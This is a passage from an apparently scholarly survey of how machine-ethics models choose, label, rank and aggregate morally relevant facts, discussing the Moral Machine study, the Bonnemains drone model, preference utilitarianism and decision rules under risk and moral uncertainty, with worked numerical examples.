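Each dilemma showed a car in an unavoidable accident. It could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the user clicked on the preferred outcome. Each group had between one and five characters, whom the program drew from a set of 20 that included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. The researchers studied nine attributes:

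- six characteristics of the groups: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status
- three features of the situation: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was inside the car or crossing the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally

Each session had 13 dilemmas, two focused on each of the six characteristics and one entirely random. The program also varied the three features of the situation at random. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each attribute affects people's choices when several vary at once. For each attribute, they calculated how much more likely a character was to survive with one value than with the alternative, averaging over the other attributes.

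The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of survival was 0.49 higher for young characters than for older ones. Users also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. The strength of the preferences varied between countries. For instance, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in a mostly Latin American one.

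Awad and colleagues did not claim that cars should follow these preferences. They observed that the preference for the young conflicts with a 2017 rule of the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which rejects any distinction based on personal features such as age. They also acknowledged that the users had chosen to take part, so they did not necessarily represent their countries. The dilemmas assumed that the car identified every character and predicted every death with complete certainty, which Awad and colleagues called technologically unrealistic.

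The choice of attributes also limits which views users can express. A user who thought that only people's family responsibilities mattered had no way to say so, and the analysis could not have discovered it. Bonnemains and colleagues object that the website leads visitors to base their choices on an "obviously biased categorization" of people as young or old, athletic or obese, law-abiding or not. Researchers can also differ on whether to include legal crossing. The car's decision cannot change whether a pedestrian is crossing legally, so the rule of listing only what changes would exclude it as a separate fact, while Awad and colleagues treat it as one of nine attributes that might matter.

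### The missing option of equal treatment

Users of the Moral Machine always had to choose one group or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made it hard to detect a preference for treating people equally. They tested this with 1,174 participants in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. They asked about one attribute at a time instead of showing mixed groups. For example, they asked whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

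Participants who were not offered the third answer, equal treatment, gave results close to those of the Moral Machine, and 87.7% of them chose to save women. Among those who were offered it, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally. According to Awad and colleagues, about 80% of this second group wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people, and equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

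In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agreed that the method of asking affects the answers, but objected to the wording of the options. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They suggested that an equally valid description of the third would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

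Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In another study, with 843 American participants, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this answer for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording on half of the questions. The wording therefore had a substantial effect, but it cannot explain the very high support for equal treatment on gender, fitness and status.

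Awad and colleagues also argued that users of the Moral Machine could have ignored any attribute they considered irrelevant. Someone who thought age should not count could have decided every case on other grounds, and if millions had done so, the analysis would have found no preference about age. Awad and colleagues then reported unpublished data from the same website. After 13 dilemmas, users could set a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, equality was the most common position for gender and fitness, but not for age, number, species or lawfulness. The slider settings clearly conflicted with the earlier choices only for social status. Users had tended to spare high-status characters in the dilemmas, but they favoured equality on the slider.

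The two teams therefore agree more than their titles and summaries suggest. When people can say that gender, fitness or social status should make no difference, most do. The teams' data conflict on age, and the reason is hard to identify. The slider users had chosen to visit the website and had just decided 13 dilemmas, some of which involved choosing between young and old. Each slider also started at a preference estimated from the user's answers, so a user who moved it towards equality may have stopped short of the midpoint. Awad and colleagues obtained similar results when they counted only the sliders that users had moved, but the starting position may still have influenced where those users stopped.

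A formal model can treat people equally by leaving out a fact about them. Bigman and Gray suggest that cars can value lives equally by ignoring gender, age and social class or failing to detect them. A modeller who relied on their surveys would omit age, while one who relied on the sliders would have some reason to include it.

Bigman and Gray's third study does not resolve the disagreement. They asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road, and 89.9% chose one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. But participants who wanted the car to consider age and ignore gender and status did not have that option.

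## Labelling facts as good or bad and ranking them

Two modellers who agree on the list of facts can still disagree about which facts are good and which matter more. Bonnemains and colleagues concede that they do not describe how to arrive at the rankings in the drone model, saying only that people have to set some and that a program could perhaps learn others.

### What benefits a drone

They define a positive fact as one that benefits the agent. What benefits a human is open to dispute, but the definition is even less clear for a drone, because "benefit" could then mean several things, each leading to different labels.

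- If a drone benefits from whatever keeps it working, its own survival is positive and its destruction is negative, but the safety of the civilians has no label.
- If it benefits from whatever serves its mission, reaching the goal and protecting the factory are positive too. The safety of the civilians still has no label.
- If "benefit" means benefit to the armed forces that operate the drone, the safety of the civilians is positive to the extent that those forces care about it.
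- If it means benefit to everyone affected, the safety of the civilians is clearly positive, but the destruction of the launcher is bad for the side that owns it.

The published labels seem to fit the armed forces' point of view best, although Bonnemains and colleagues don't say so. They chose a utilitarian framework because most artificial agents are meant to be helpful rather than selfish, which suggests they were not thinking of the drone's own interests. In the 2016 version, they wrote that a label can rest on what society thinks or on the agent's values, which may differ.

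### A neutral label for the drone's destruction

Changing one label can change a verdict. The published model labels the drone's destruction (d°) negative, but the definitions also allow a modeller to leave it neutral. A modeller might do so because a drone is worth having only for what it can achieve, and the model already counts the missed goal and the threatened factory as losses. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, changes only this label.

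1. Blocking the missile now has one positive fact, h (humans safe), and two negative facts, o° (goal not reached) and s° (factory threatened).
2. Blocking is good by assumption, so it passes double effect's test of the nature of the decision.
3. No negative fact is a means to a positive one. The humans are safe because the drone stops the missile, and neither the missed goal nor the threat to the factory contributes to that.
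4. The negative facts are proportional to the positive one under both aggregation criteria, because o° ⊏ h and s° ⊏ h are published assumptions.

Double effect therefore accepts blocking the missile, which it rejected when the drone's destruction was negative. The utilitarian verdicts stay the same.

If an undamaged drone (d) stays positive, the verdict on pursuing the goal doesn't change. If it becomes neutral too, the OneForEach criterion no longer requires harm to humans to be proportional to d, but still requires it to be proportional to reaching the goal. The paper contains no judgement about that, so the modeller would have to add one.

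Leaving the drone's destruction off the list of facts would have the same effect on the verdict about blocking as labelling it neutral. But the neutral label is easier to criticise, because the destruction stays on the list and readers can see that the modeller gave it no moral importance.

### Other rankings of humans and goods

Reversing the published ranking to put goods above humans would also reverse the preferences between single facts: d, o and s would each be preferred to h, and h° would be preferred to each of d°, o° and s°. Pursuing the goal would then bring both the greater good and the lesser evil under either aggregation criterion, so the two utilitarian verdicts would swap.

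The model's decisions also depend on which field each fact is assigned to. The published model classes the factory as a good, but people work in it, and the army may need its munitions to protect other people. If a modeller moves the factory to the field of humans and still ranks humans above goods, the model ranks neither safe civilians nor an undamaged factory above the other. Neither blocking nor pursuing the goal is then the lesser evil under EachForOne or the greater good under OneForEach, so both decisions are undetermined.

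| Treatment of fields | Block the missile | Pursue the goal | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Published |
| No ranking | Undetermined | Undetermined | Published |
| Goods above humans | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Own calculation |
| Humans above goods, factory counted with humans | Undetermined | Undetermined | Own calculation |

The swap shows how much the verdicts depend on the ranking. It does not show that the ranking is discretionary, because hardly any careful modeller would rank all goods above all humans. The other two alternatives are easier to defend, and Bonnemains and colleagues themselves consider leaving the fields unranked.

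### Why a ranking of fields ignores magnitude

A ranking of fields ignores the size of a harm because the rule uses no information about a fact except its field. "Humans harmed" belongs to the field of humans no matter how badly the missile hurts them, so all six preferences in the drone model stay the same.

A modeller could bring magnitude back by giving each harm a number, but this requires an exchange rate between injuries and factories, which the fields were meant to avoid. The modeller could instead use narrower fields, for example by ranking deaths and serious injuries above essential infrastructure, and essential infrastructure above minor injuries. A bruise would then no longer outweigh a munitions factory. But an injury just serious enough for the top field would outweigh any number of factories, while a slightly milder injury would not outweigh a single factory. Narrower fields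 reduce the number of absurd verdicts, but the modeller has to decide where to draw the boundaries between them.

### The same harm under two frameworks

For double effect, Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to humans is proportional to an undamaged factory (h° ⊏ s). This does not formally contradict the ranking of humans above goods, but the two are hard to defend together.

Someone who accepts the ranking can hardly think that the harm is less important than the factory, so the harm can be proportional only if the two are about equally important. But then a second factory, or a much more valuable one, should outweigh the harm, whereas under the ranking of fields no quantity of goods can.

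The preference and proportionality relations can differ because preference is about which outcome is better, while proportionality is about which harms an agent may allow for the sake of a good. People often think an agent may choose the worse of two outcomes. But this doesn't explain why a factory should be comparable with human safety under one relation and never under the other.

A modeller could add a rule that a harm is proportional to a good only if the harm is no worse than losing that good. The ranking makes harm to humans worse than a threatened factory, so the modeller would have to remove h° ⊏ s, and pursuing the goal would then fail double effect under both criteria. Blocking the missile would still fail because the drone's destruction is a means, so the drone would have no acceptable decision. If the modeller also labelled the drone's destruction neutral, blocking would be acceptable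 and pursuing the goal would not, which matches the utilitarian verdicts.

### Separate models of the Good and the Right

The drone model takes its labels and rankings as given. Other researchers derive them from something more general, such as rights, values or preferences. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides moral reasoning into four parts. An action model simulates what happens after each action, and a causal model traces which events the action caused. Neither contains any ethics. A model of the Good then evaluates the events, and a model of the Right determines which actions are permissible.

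They object to earlier programs in which the programmer directly entered, for instance, that a certain action ends in an intentional killing. They want to shift the burden of moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself".

The model of the Good can use values or rights. If it uses values, an event is good if it displays a value, bad if it displays the opposite, and neither if it is unrelated to the value. If it uses rights, an event that involves people is bad if it negates a right and good otherwise. The program calculates the weight of each good or bad effect by multiplying the number of people affected, the weight of their group, and the weight of the value or right. An event's overall weight is the total weight of its good effects minus the total weight of its bad ones.

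Berreby and colleagues test the system on a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. Out of 100 patients, each treatment would cure some, kill some and leave the rest unchanged. In one version, the only value is helpfulness. Curing displays it, killing displays the opposite, and leaving a patient unchanged does neither. In the other, the Good is respect for the right to life. All weights are 1. The paper does not give the totals for the right to life, but they follow from its rules.

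| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total for helpfulness | Total for the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Act utilitarianism permits the action with the highest total, so it permits only Gamma in the version with helpfulness and only Alpha in the version with the right to life. The medical facts and the model of the Right are the same in both versions.

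The difference comes from the unchanged patients. They are neutral under helpfulness, but under the right to life each counts as a good result because the treatment did not kill them. If they were neutral there too, the totals would again be −5, 5 and 20. As with the drone's destruction, the result depends on whether one kind of fact is labelled neutral.

Double effect also depends on the choice, permitting only Beta under helpfulness but both Alpha and Beta under the right to life. It never permits Gamma, because 30 of Gamma's cures need organs from patients the treatment kills. A rule against killing and a Kantian rule against using people merely as means forbid all three treatments in both versions, because neither rule depends on the model of the Good.

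The separation makes this kind of experiment easy, since a modeller can replace one part and keep the others constant. It also moves a good deal of reasoning into the program, which infers that a treatment is harmful. But people still choose the values and rights, state which events display or negate them, and set the weights. For example, Berreby and colleagues suggest that saving children may be more significant than saving adults, and they describe assigning weights as nontrivial.

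In the medical case, equal weights mean that one death cancels out one cure. This is questionable, because dying is presumably worse than continuing to live with the disease. If a death counted four times as much as a cure, Alpha would have the highest total even under helpfulness, at −65, while the others would each have −70.

### Actions that promote or demote values

Other models attach the labels to actions or to transitions, which are moves from one state of the world to another. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) uses a valuation function that marks transitions as promoting or demoting an agent's values. In its example, the agent ranks safety above good conditions and good conditions above privacy, and stepping into water demotes good conditions. Transitions irrelevant to all the agent's values have no label.

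*Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) presents a system for reasoning about actions with several values. It defines an action as promoting a value if performing it is "in the spirit of the value". In its example, a man named Hal can take insulin, which promotes the value "Hal's life" and may demote "Carla's life" and "property". Under this definition, an action can promote a value even if it fails to achieve anything, but the modeller has to judge what the spirit of a value is.

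Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, criticise models that label whole transitions as promoting a value. Such a label does not show which feature of the new state promotes the value. It can also imply that more is always better, although one beer may promote happiness while eight lead to a hangover.

One approach attaches values to single propositions and uses thresholds rather than a ranking. An agent gives each proposition a score for each value, and the proposition is acceptable if every score meets the agent's minimum standard for that value. For instance, someone who cares little about the taste of coffee accepts both good and bad coffee, while someone with a high standard accepts only good coffee. The agent may perform only actions that introduce acceptable propositions.

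With this method, the modeller does not need to rank humans above goods in the drone example. Harmed humans might score 1 for human safety, while a threatened factory and a destroyed drone each score 1 for military advantage. If both standards are 2, neither decision is acceptable. If the modeller lowers the standard for military advantage to 1, blocking the missile becomes acceptable but pursuing the goal does not. The standards replace the ranking, with the advantage that a minor injury can score better than a death. However, a proposition without a score for a value passes the test for that value, so if the modeller forgets to score harm to humans, the program will accept it.

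Lorini (2021), in *A Logic of Evaluation*, derives an agent's preferences from its values without numbers or a ranking. Let Sat(w) be the set of the agent's values that situation w satisfies. Then v is at least as good as w exactly when v satisfies every value that w satisfies:

w ⪯ v if and only if Sat(w) ⊆ Sat(v)

This is hard to dispute when one situation is better in some respect and worse in none, but dilemmas rarely have that form. If the drone's values are safe humans and an undamaged factory, each decision satisfies one value and violates the other. Neither set of satisfied values includes the other, so the outcomes are incomparable. Lorini would allow a rational agent to choose either if no better alternative is available. The modeller would have to add a ranking or weights to get a definite preference.

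Lorini also gives a reason to be careful about labelling facts one at a time. Mary is organising a party. She values inviting Ann and she values inviting Bob, but she does not value inviting both, because they have just had a bad break-up and the evening would be embarrassing. Unlike a fixed list of good and bad facts, the drone model can express some of this, because its labelling functions take a whole world state and may give the same fact different labels in different states.

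In Lorini's logic, values belong to particular agents, but using it does not require accepting moral anti-realism. For example, two people, Ann and Bob, may both believe that unfair acts are deplorable, while Ann thinks fairness means maximising total utility and Bob thinks it means helping the worst-off person as much as possible. They would give a program different values even though they share an ultimate principle, which may be objectively true.

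### Preferences in a physical world

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) tries to define the good without a handwritten list of good and bad facts. Preference utilitarianism holds that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Earlier formal versions start with a list of agents and a utility function for each, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent wants it. A physical world contains no such list, so someone has to work out which parts of it are agents and what they want.

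Oesterheld uses a cellular system, a simple artificial world made of cells. Each cell is in one of a finite number of states, and a fixed rule computes the next state of the world from the current one. A structure is any pattern in a finite set of cells, and a history h is the world's whole sequence of states.

If we found a very odd organism, we could put it into different environments and see what it tends to bring about. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, makes this idea precise. The hypothesis is that a structure has the purpose of maximising a utility function u, and the evidence is that the structure exists at time step i, written str@i:

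P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

P(u) is the prior probability of the goal u, before anyone considers the structure. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximise u would pick this structure. P(str@i) is the prior probability of the structure. If almost any structure would serve a goal equally well, this one is little evidence for that goal. For example, disorder increases almost everywhere, so we don't conclude that increasing it is an object's goal.

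The core formula gives the value of a history:

Σᵢ Σ_str@i Σᵤ P(u | str@i) · u(h)

To calculate a structure's welfare, we multiply the number that each possible utility function assigns to the history by the probability that the structure has that function, and add up the results. Then we add up the welfare of all structures at all time steps. The best history has the highest total.

The formula replaces the labels, but it still requires several choices, including what counts as an agent. Oesterheld includes every finite structure, because life, consciousness and personhood are hard to define in physical terms. Oesterheld hopes that structures such as rocks will mostly have constant utility functions, which give every history the same number and so make no difference. In a companion essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld argues that moral standing is a matter of degree, and that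 humans have stronger preferences than mice, and mice stronger ones than bacteria. A drone that steers towards missile launchers in many situations would presumably have some standing as well. This would give "beneficial for the agent" a literal meaning, but many people would deny that a drone's goal should count at all against the safety of civilians.

Inferring preferences also requires choices. Oesterheld calls the priors "ultimately subjective" and suggests giving simpler utility functions a higher probability, with simplicity measured by the length of a function's description in some programming language. An invented example shows how much the choice of priors can matter. Suppose a structure has only two possible goals, and someone pursuing goal 1 would be four times as likely to choose that structure as someone pursuing goal 2. History A is worth 10 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2,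 while history B is worth 0 under goal 1 and 14 under goal 2.

- If the goals have equal priors, their probabilities given the structure are 0.8 and 0.2. The structure's welfare is 8 in history A and 2.8 in history B.
- If the priors are 0.2 and 0.8, both probabilities are 0.5. Its welfare is 5 in history A and 7 in history B.

The structure and its behaviour are the same in both cases, but a different history is better in each. The other probability, P(str@i | u), depends on what a rational chooser would do, and Oesterheld notes that decision theorists disagree about this.

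Adding up utilities also requires weighing one individual's preferences against another's. The functions u and 2u describe the same preferences, since doubling every number does not change their order or relative distances, but an individual with 2u counts twice as much in the sum. One convention would be to restrict all utility functions to the same range, such as 0 to 1, though this assumes that everyone's strongest preferences matter equally. Oesterheld acknowledges that the formula makes the problem more explicit without solving it, and sets it aside.

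The decision to base the good on preferences comes before all of these. The essay on Reducing Suffering rejects moral realism and compares the foundations of ethics to the axioms of mathematics, which people have to adopt explicitly. It favours preferences partly because pleasure is hard to define for arbitrary agents. It also argues that preference utilitarianism can answer objections of the form "nobody wants that", because a machine that satisfies preferences won't bring about a result nobody wants. This works when everyone agrees, but when a majority wants something terrible for a minority, the sum may favour the majority, and the formula does not exclude malicious preferences. Excluding them would require a moral reason that does not come from the preferences themselves.

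Nobody can currently check what results these choices would give, because the formula is incomputable. It involves all possible utility functions and all finite structures, and the sum may be infinite or depend on the order of its terms. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total, and that this is hard to rule out because the total is so difficult to compute.

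## Combining facts, risks and theories into one verdict

Modellers who agree on every fact, label and ranking can still reach different verdicts, because an outcome usually contains several good and bad facts and they have to decide how to combine them. Most decisions also have uncertain outcomes, and people are often unsure which moral theory is correct. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of aggregation that a machine may need.

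- Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option into one evaluation.
- Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across the ways the world might be and the moral theories that might be correct.
- Social aggregation combines the judgements of different people.

They argue that social aggregation cannot replace the other two, because deciding whose judgements to combine, and how, is itself a moral choice.

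### Comparing sets of facts

The drone model aggregates values using one of two criteria, each of which compares two sets of facts. EachForOne requires every fact in the first set to be preferred or proportional to at least one fact in the second. OneForEach requires every fact in the second set to have at least one fact in the first that is preferred or proportional to it. Under the doctrine of double effect, pursuing the drone's goal is acceptable with EachForOne but not with OneForEach, because Bonnemains and colleagues hold that harm to humans is proportional to an undamaged factory but not to an undamaged drone.

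Both criteria have serious defects, which the following calculations show. They are not in the paper.

Suppose a rescue robot can either splint a broken leg (a) or free a trapped child (b). Freeing the child is better, so both criteria rank {b} above {a}. Now suppose that freeing the child would also let the robot recover a lost phone (t), which matters much less than splinting the leg. EachForOne then reverses its ranking and puts {a} above {b, t}, because a only has to be better than one member of the other set, and it is better than t. It doesn't rank {b, t} above {a}, because t would also have to be better than a.

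OneForEach has the same kind of defect when it compares harms. Let n1 be a broken leg, n2 a scratched door and n3 a death, so that n2 is the least bad and n3 the worst. Both criteria rank {n1} above {n3}, as they should. But if the death comes with a scratched door, OneForEach ranks {n2, n3} above {n1}, because the scratched door is preferable to the broken leg and the death has no effect on the ranking.

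When every fact is ranked against every other, EachForOne compares only the lowest-ranked members of the two sets, and OneForEach compares only the highest-ranked. The lowest-ranked benefit is a poor measure of how good an outcome is, but the lowest-ranked harm is the worst one, which matters a great deal. A modeller could therefore use OneForEach for benefits and EachForOne for harms. This mixture avoids judging an outcome by its smallest benefit or its mildest harm, and it leaves the published utilitarian verdicts on the drone unchanged.

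The mixed criterion still cannot take into account how many people die. Suppose a trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it towards one other worker, and the model lists each worker's survival as a separate fact. Because all lives are equal, no death is preferable to any other, and the criterion ranks neither outcome above the other. Bonnemains and colleagues avoid this by treating "five people are alive" as a single fact and ranking it above one person being alive, so the criterion works in that case only because they did the counting before the program started.

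OneForEach has further problems when used for proportionality. Suppose that pursuing the goal would also scratch the drone's paint. The scratch is less important than an undamaged drone, a destroyed launcher or an undamaged factory, so it is proportional to all three. Each benefit now has a harm proportional to it, so the extra harm makes an unacceptable decision acceptable under OneForEach. A decision with benefits and no harms would fail, because no harm would be proportional to the benefits.

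EachForOne doesn't have these problems. Extra harms can only make its proportionality test harder to pass, and extra benefits can only make it easier. However, it tests each harm separately. If the missile endangered ten villages and harm to each were proportional to the factory, a single factory would justify harming all ten. EachForOne is still the more defensible of the two for proportionality, which favours the verdict that the drone may pursue its goal. That verdict depends on the assumption that harm to humans is proportional to a factory.

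### Weights and priorities

A modeller who wants the number and size of harms to count can give each harm a weight and add them up. The alternative is to rank the considerations in strict priority order, compare the options on the most important one, and use the next only to break a tie.

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) illustrate a weighted sum by giving an injury a value of −10 and a death −100. Ten injuries are then exactly as bad as one death, which they say does not match intuition. The table extends their example to a choice between causing one death and causing some number of injuries.

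| Number of injuries | Total for the injuries | Total for one death | Better option by weighted sum | Better option if deaths have priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −50 | −100 | Injuries | Injuries |
| 11 | −110 | −100 | Death | Injuries |
| 1,000 | −10,000 | −100 | Death | Injuries |

Changing the value of a death to −1,000 would move the tipping point from 10 injuries to 100, and no finite value would remove it. A priority order has no tipping point, so it ranks any number of injuries as better than one death, even if the injuries leave a thousand people paralysed. People will probably find the priority order more plausible if they think of the injuries as bruises, and the sum more plausible if they think of paralysis.

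Baum and Slavkovik compare similar rules in a content moderation case. A program has to decide whether to remove a news post containing a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl after a napalm attack. They record how three features of the photograph bear on each option.

| Feature | Remove the post | Leave it online |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a naked child | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Is in the public domain | Neutral | Favourable |
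| Is a historical document | Unfavourable | Favourable |

If the program counts favourable marks, removal scores 1 and leaving the post online scores 2. Another possible rule uses only the most decisive feature of each option. If that feature is the photograph's historical importance for removal and the child's nakedness for leaving it online, both options get an unfavourable mark and tie.

The program then has to convert these evaluations into permissions. If an option needs at least two favourable marks, only leaving the post online is permissible, but if a single unfavourable mark vetoes an option, neither is permissible. Two modellers could therefore agree on every mark in the table and still disagree about whether either option is permissible.

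In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) argue against relying on weights alone. They imagine a hospital robot beside a patient who needs resuscitation. The robot has enough power to resuscitate the patient, but not to return to its charging station afterwards. If other patients are likely to need resuscitation later, leaving to recharge can have the greater total expected benefit. Baum et al. still think the robot should treat the patient in front of it, partly because people would not trust a robot they had seen turn away.

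Their solution is a ranked list of principles that filters the options before the robot considers efficiency. In the example, the robot must answer a high-priority request. If the request has low priority and the robot lacks the power to answer it and return, the robot must recharge.

The filter requires the robot to know how urgent each request is, but the hospital deliberately withholds this information because patients who could state a priority might always claim the highest. The robot only has probabilities, and with uncertain facts the priority order needs weights. Baum and colleagues therefore give each principle a numerical relevance and combine it with the probability that the principle applies. The numbers must follow the ranking, but the ranking does not determine how far apart they are. They say it is a design decision whether many lower-ranked principles can together outweigh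 a few higher-ranked ones.

### Decisions under risk

The standard way to evaluate a risky option is to calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) tests an alternative on a university library's automated system.

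A student asks the system for help the night before a test. The system's records show that all the other students have borrowed the same book, so it is probably useful, but recommending it would mean using their data without consent. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The probability of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out.

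Recommending the book raises the student's probability of passing from 30% to 54%. If a pass is worth 1 and discovery is worth −1, the expected value is 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49 for recommending the book and 0.30 for ignoring it. If discovery is worth −5, the expected value of recommending the book falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, so ignoring it is better. The better option changes when discovery is worth −4.8, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that discovery is worth −5 rather than −4.

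The alternative is hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A person imagines looking back on the decision from each possible outcome and asks whether it was a mistake given what they knew at the time. In Hansson's example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they toss and lose, they can defend the decision because they had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If they take the apple, they have no such defence for missing the chance of a holiday. So they should toss the coin, and they can conclude this without knowing how many apples a holiday is worth.

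Kolker and colleagues turn this into a program that generates an argument for each action from each of its possible outcomes. An argument from outcome x of action A attacks an argument from outcome y of action B if two conditions hold:

1. Outcome y violated a moral principle that x did not. For a utilitarian, this means that x had more utility than y.
2. Action B was more likely than A to violate the principle. For a utilitarian, A had the higher expected utility.

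The second condition stops people from criticising a sensible decision merely because it turned out badly. If some action has no attacked outcomes, the program chooses it. Otherwise, it chooses the action whose unattacked outcomes have the highest total probability.

With one utilitarian theory and one scale of utility, this procedure gives the same answer as expected value whenever a single action has the highest expected utility. The paper does not state this, but it follows from the two conditions. No other action can meet the second condition against the best one, so none of the best action's outcomes can be attacked. Every other action has at least one outcome that is worse than some outcome of the best action, so at least one of its outcomes is attacked. In the library case, the program recommends the book when discovery is worth −1 but not when it is worth −5.

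The procedure can differ from expected value when the modeller sorts utilities into classes and treats any utility in a higher class as immeasurably more important than those below. If the holiday is in a higher class than the apple, the program chooses the coin without needing an exchange rate between them. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the higher class then takes priority however small its probability. A person would have to give up a lifetime supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday. Similarly, if discovery is in a higher class than passing the test, the program ignores the book, even if the book would guarantee a pass and the chance of discovery were one in a million.

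A strict rule has the same difficulty, because almost no action is permissible if any chance of breaking the rule makes an action wrong. Kolker and colleagues report that people often suggest treating an action as wrong only if the probability of a violation exceeds some threshold. They add that the exact threshold is debatable, and that making it depend on the action's benefits could turn the theory into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

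What a threshold permits also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose the limit is 1% and a robot performs 100 independent actions, each with a 0.9% chance of injuring someone. Each action is permissible, but the chance of at least one injury is about 60%. A modeller who evaluated the series as one plan would reject it.

### Ranking moral theories

The calculations so far have mostly used one moral theory each. A modeller who is unsure which theory is correct can use several and rank them. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that evaluates each action by several ethical principles. The program compares the actions by the highest-ranked principle first, then by the next one if they tie.

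They apply it to an old problem about lying. Agent A is hiding in B's house, and C asks B where A is, intending to kill A. B can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. B has moral rules against lying and for preventing murder, and also wants to avoid trouble with C.

| Action | Do what a moral rule or desire supports | Avoid what a moral rule forbids | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
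| Lie | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Refuse to answer | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Refusing is the right action for B because it satisfies all three principles. B ranks double effect first and avoiding what a rule forbids second, but refusing would win under any order. If B couldn't refuse, telling the truth would also win under any order, because it satisfies double effect and every principle that lying satisfies. The program would then tell a murderer where to find his victim. Anyone who objects to this result would have to dispute how the table classifies the actions.

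The order of the principles does matter in their other example, which features Robin Hood. One principle supports actions that are moral but not desired, and another supports actions that are desired. Both apply only to actions with no immoral consequences. Giving money to Paul, who is poor, satisfies the first principle. Stealing from Prince John and courting Marian both satisfy the second. Robin ranks the first principle higher, so the program has him give money to Paul. If he ranked the second higher, it would have him steal or court Marian instead.

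In their 2025 paper, Kolker and colleagues extend this approach to uncertain outcomes and plans with several steps. Their program evaluates policies, which specify what to do in each state at each time. It accepts a ranking of moral theories in which some can be tied. If a higher-ranked theory favours one policy, the program ignores any criticism of that policy based on lower-ranked theories. When theories are tied, the program uses hypothetical retrospection and chooses the policy with the lowest "non-acceptability", which measures how likely the policy is to lead to an outcome open to criticism.

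The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the main experiment, one theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

- If the theories are equal, Hal steals the insulin, because his life is at greater risk. Non-acceptability is 0.109, partly because he may steal it and die anyway.
- If Hal's welfare ranks first, he steals it and non-acceptability is 0.
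- If Carla's welfare ranks first, he waits at home, because no risk to her is permissible.
- If an equally ranked rule against stealing joins the two equal theories, he still steals, but non-acceptability rises to 0.237. - If the rule instead allows theft with compensation, and Carla's welfare ranks below both this rule and Hal's welfare, he steals the insulin and leaves her as much money as he can. Non-acceptability is 0.147.

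The probabilities are the same in all these versions. Reversing the order of two theories is enough to change what Hal should do.

Kolker and colleagues also let the modeller set a budget for non-moral costs, because a moral policy might otherwise never achieve its practical goal. For example, an investment program might keep donating to charity until the business that owns it is bankrupt. The budget limits how much the owner has to spend on acting morally, so its size is another value input.

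### Credences and common scales

A ranking can't express that someone finds one theory slightly more plausible than another. For this, a modeller can use credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Baum and Slavkovik define the value of an option a by the following sum:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

Here c is a possible state of the world, v is a moral theory's way of assigning values, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that both are correct. The formula treats moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about the weather. The program uses each theory to value the option in each possible state, then weights each value by Pr(c, v).

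The formula works only if the theories' values are on a common scale. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman designed a system in which theories vote on what to do. In their 2023 paper, Kolker and colleagues say that this system has trouble comparing utilitarian theories, which score actions, with deontological theories, which tend to classify them as permissible or impermissible. It is unclear what number should represent "impermissible".

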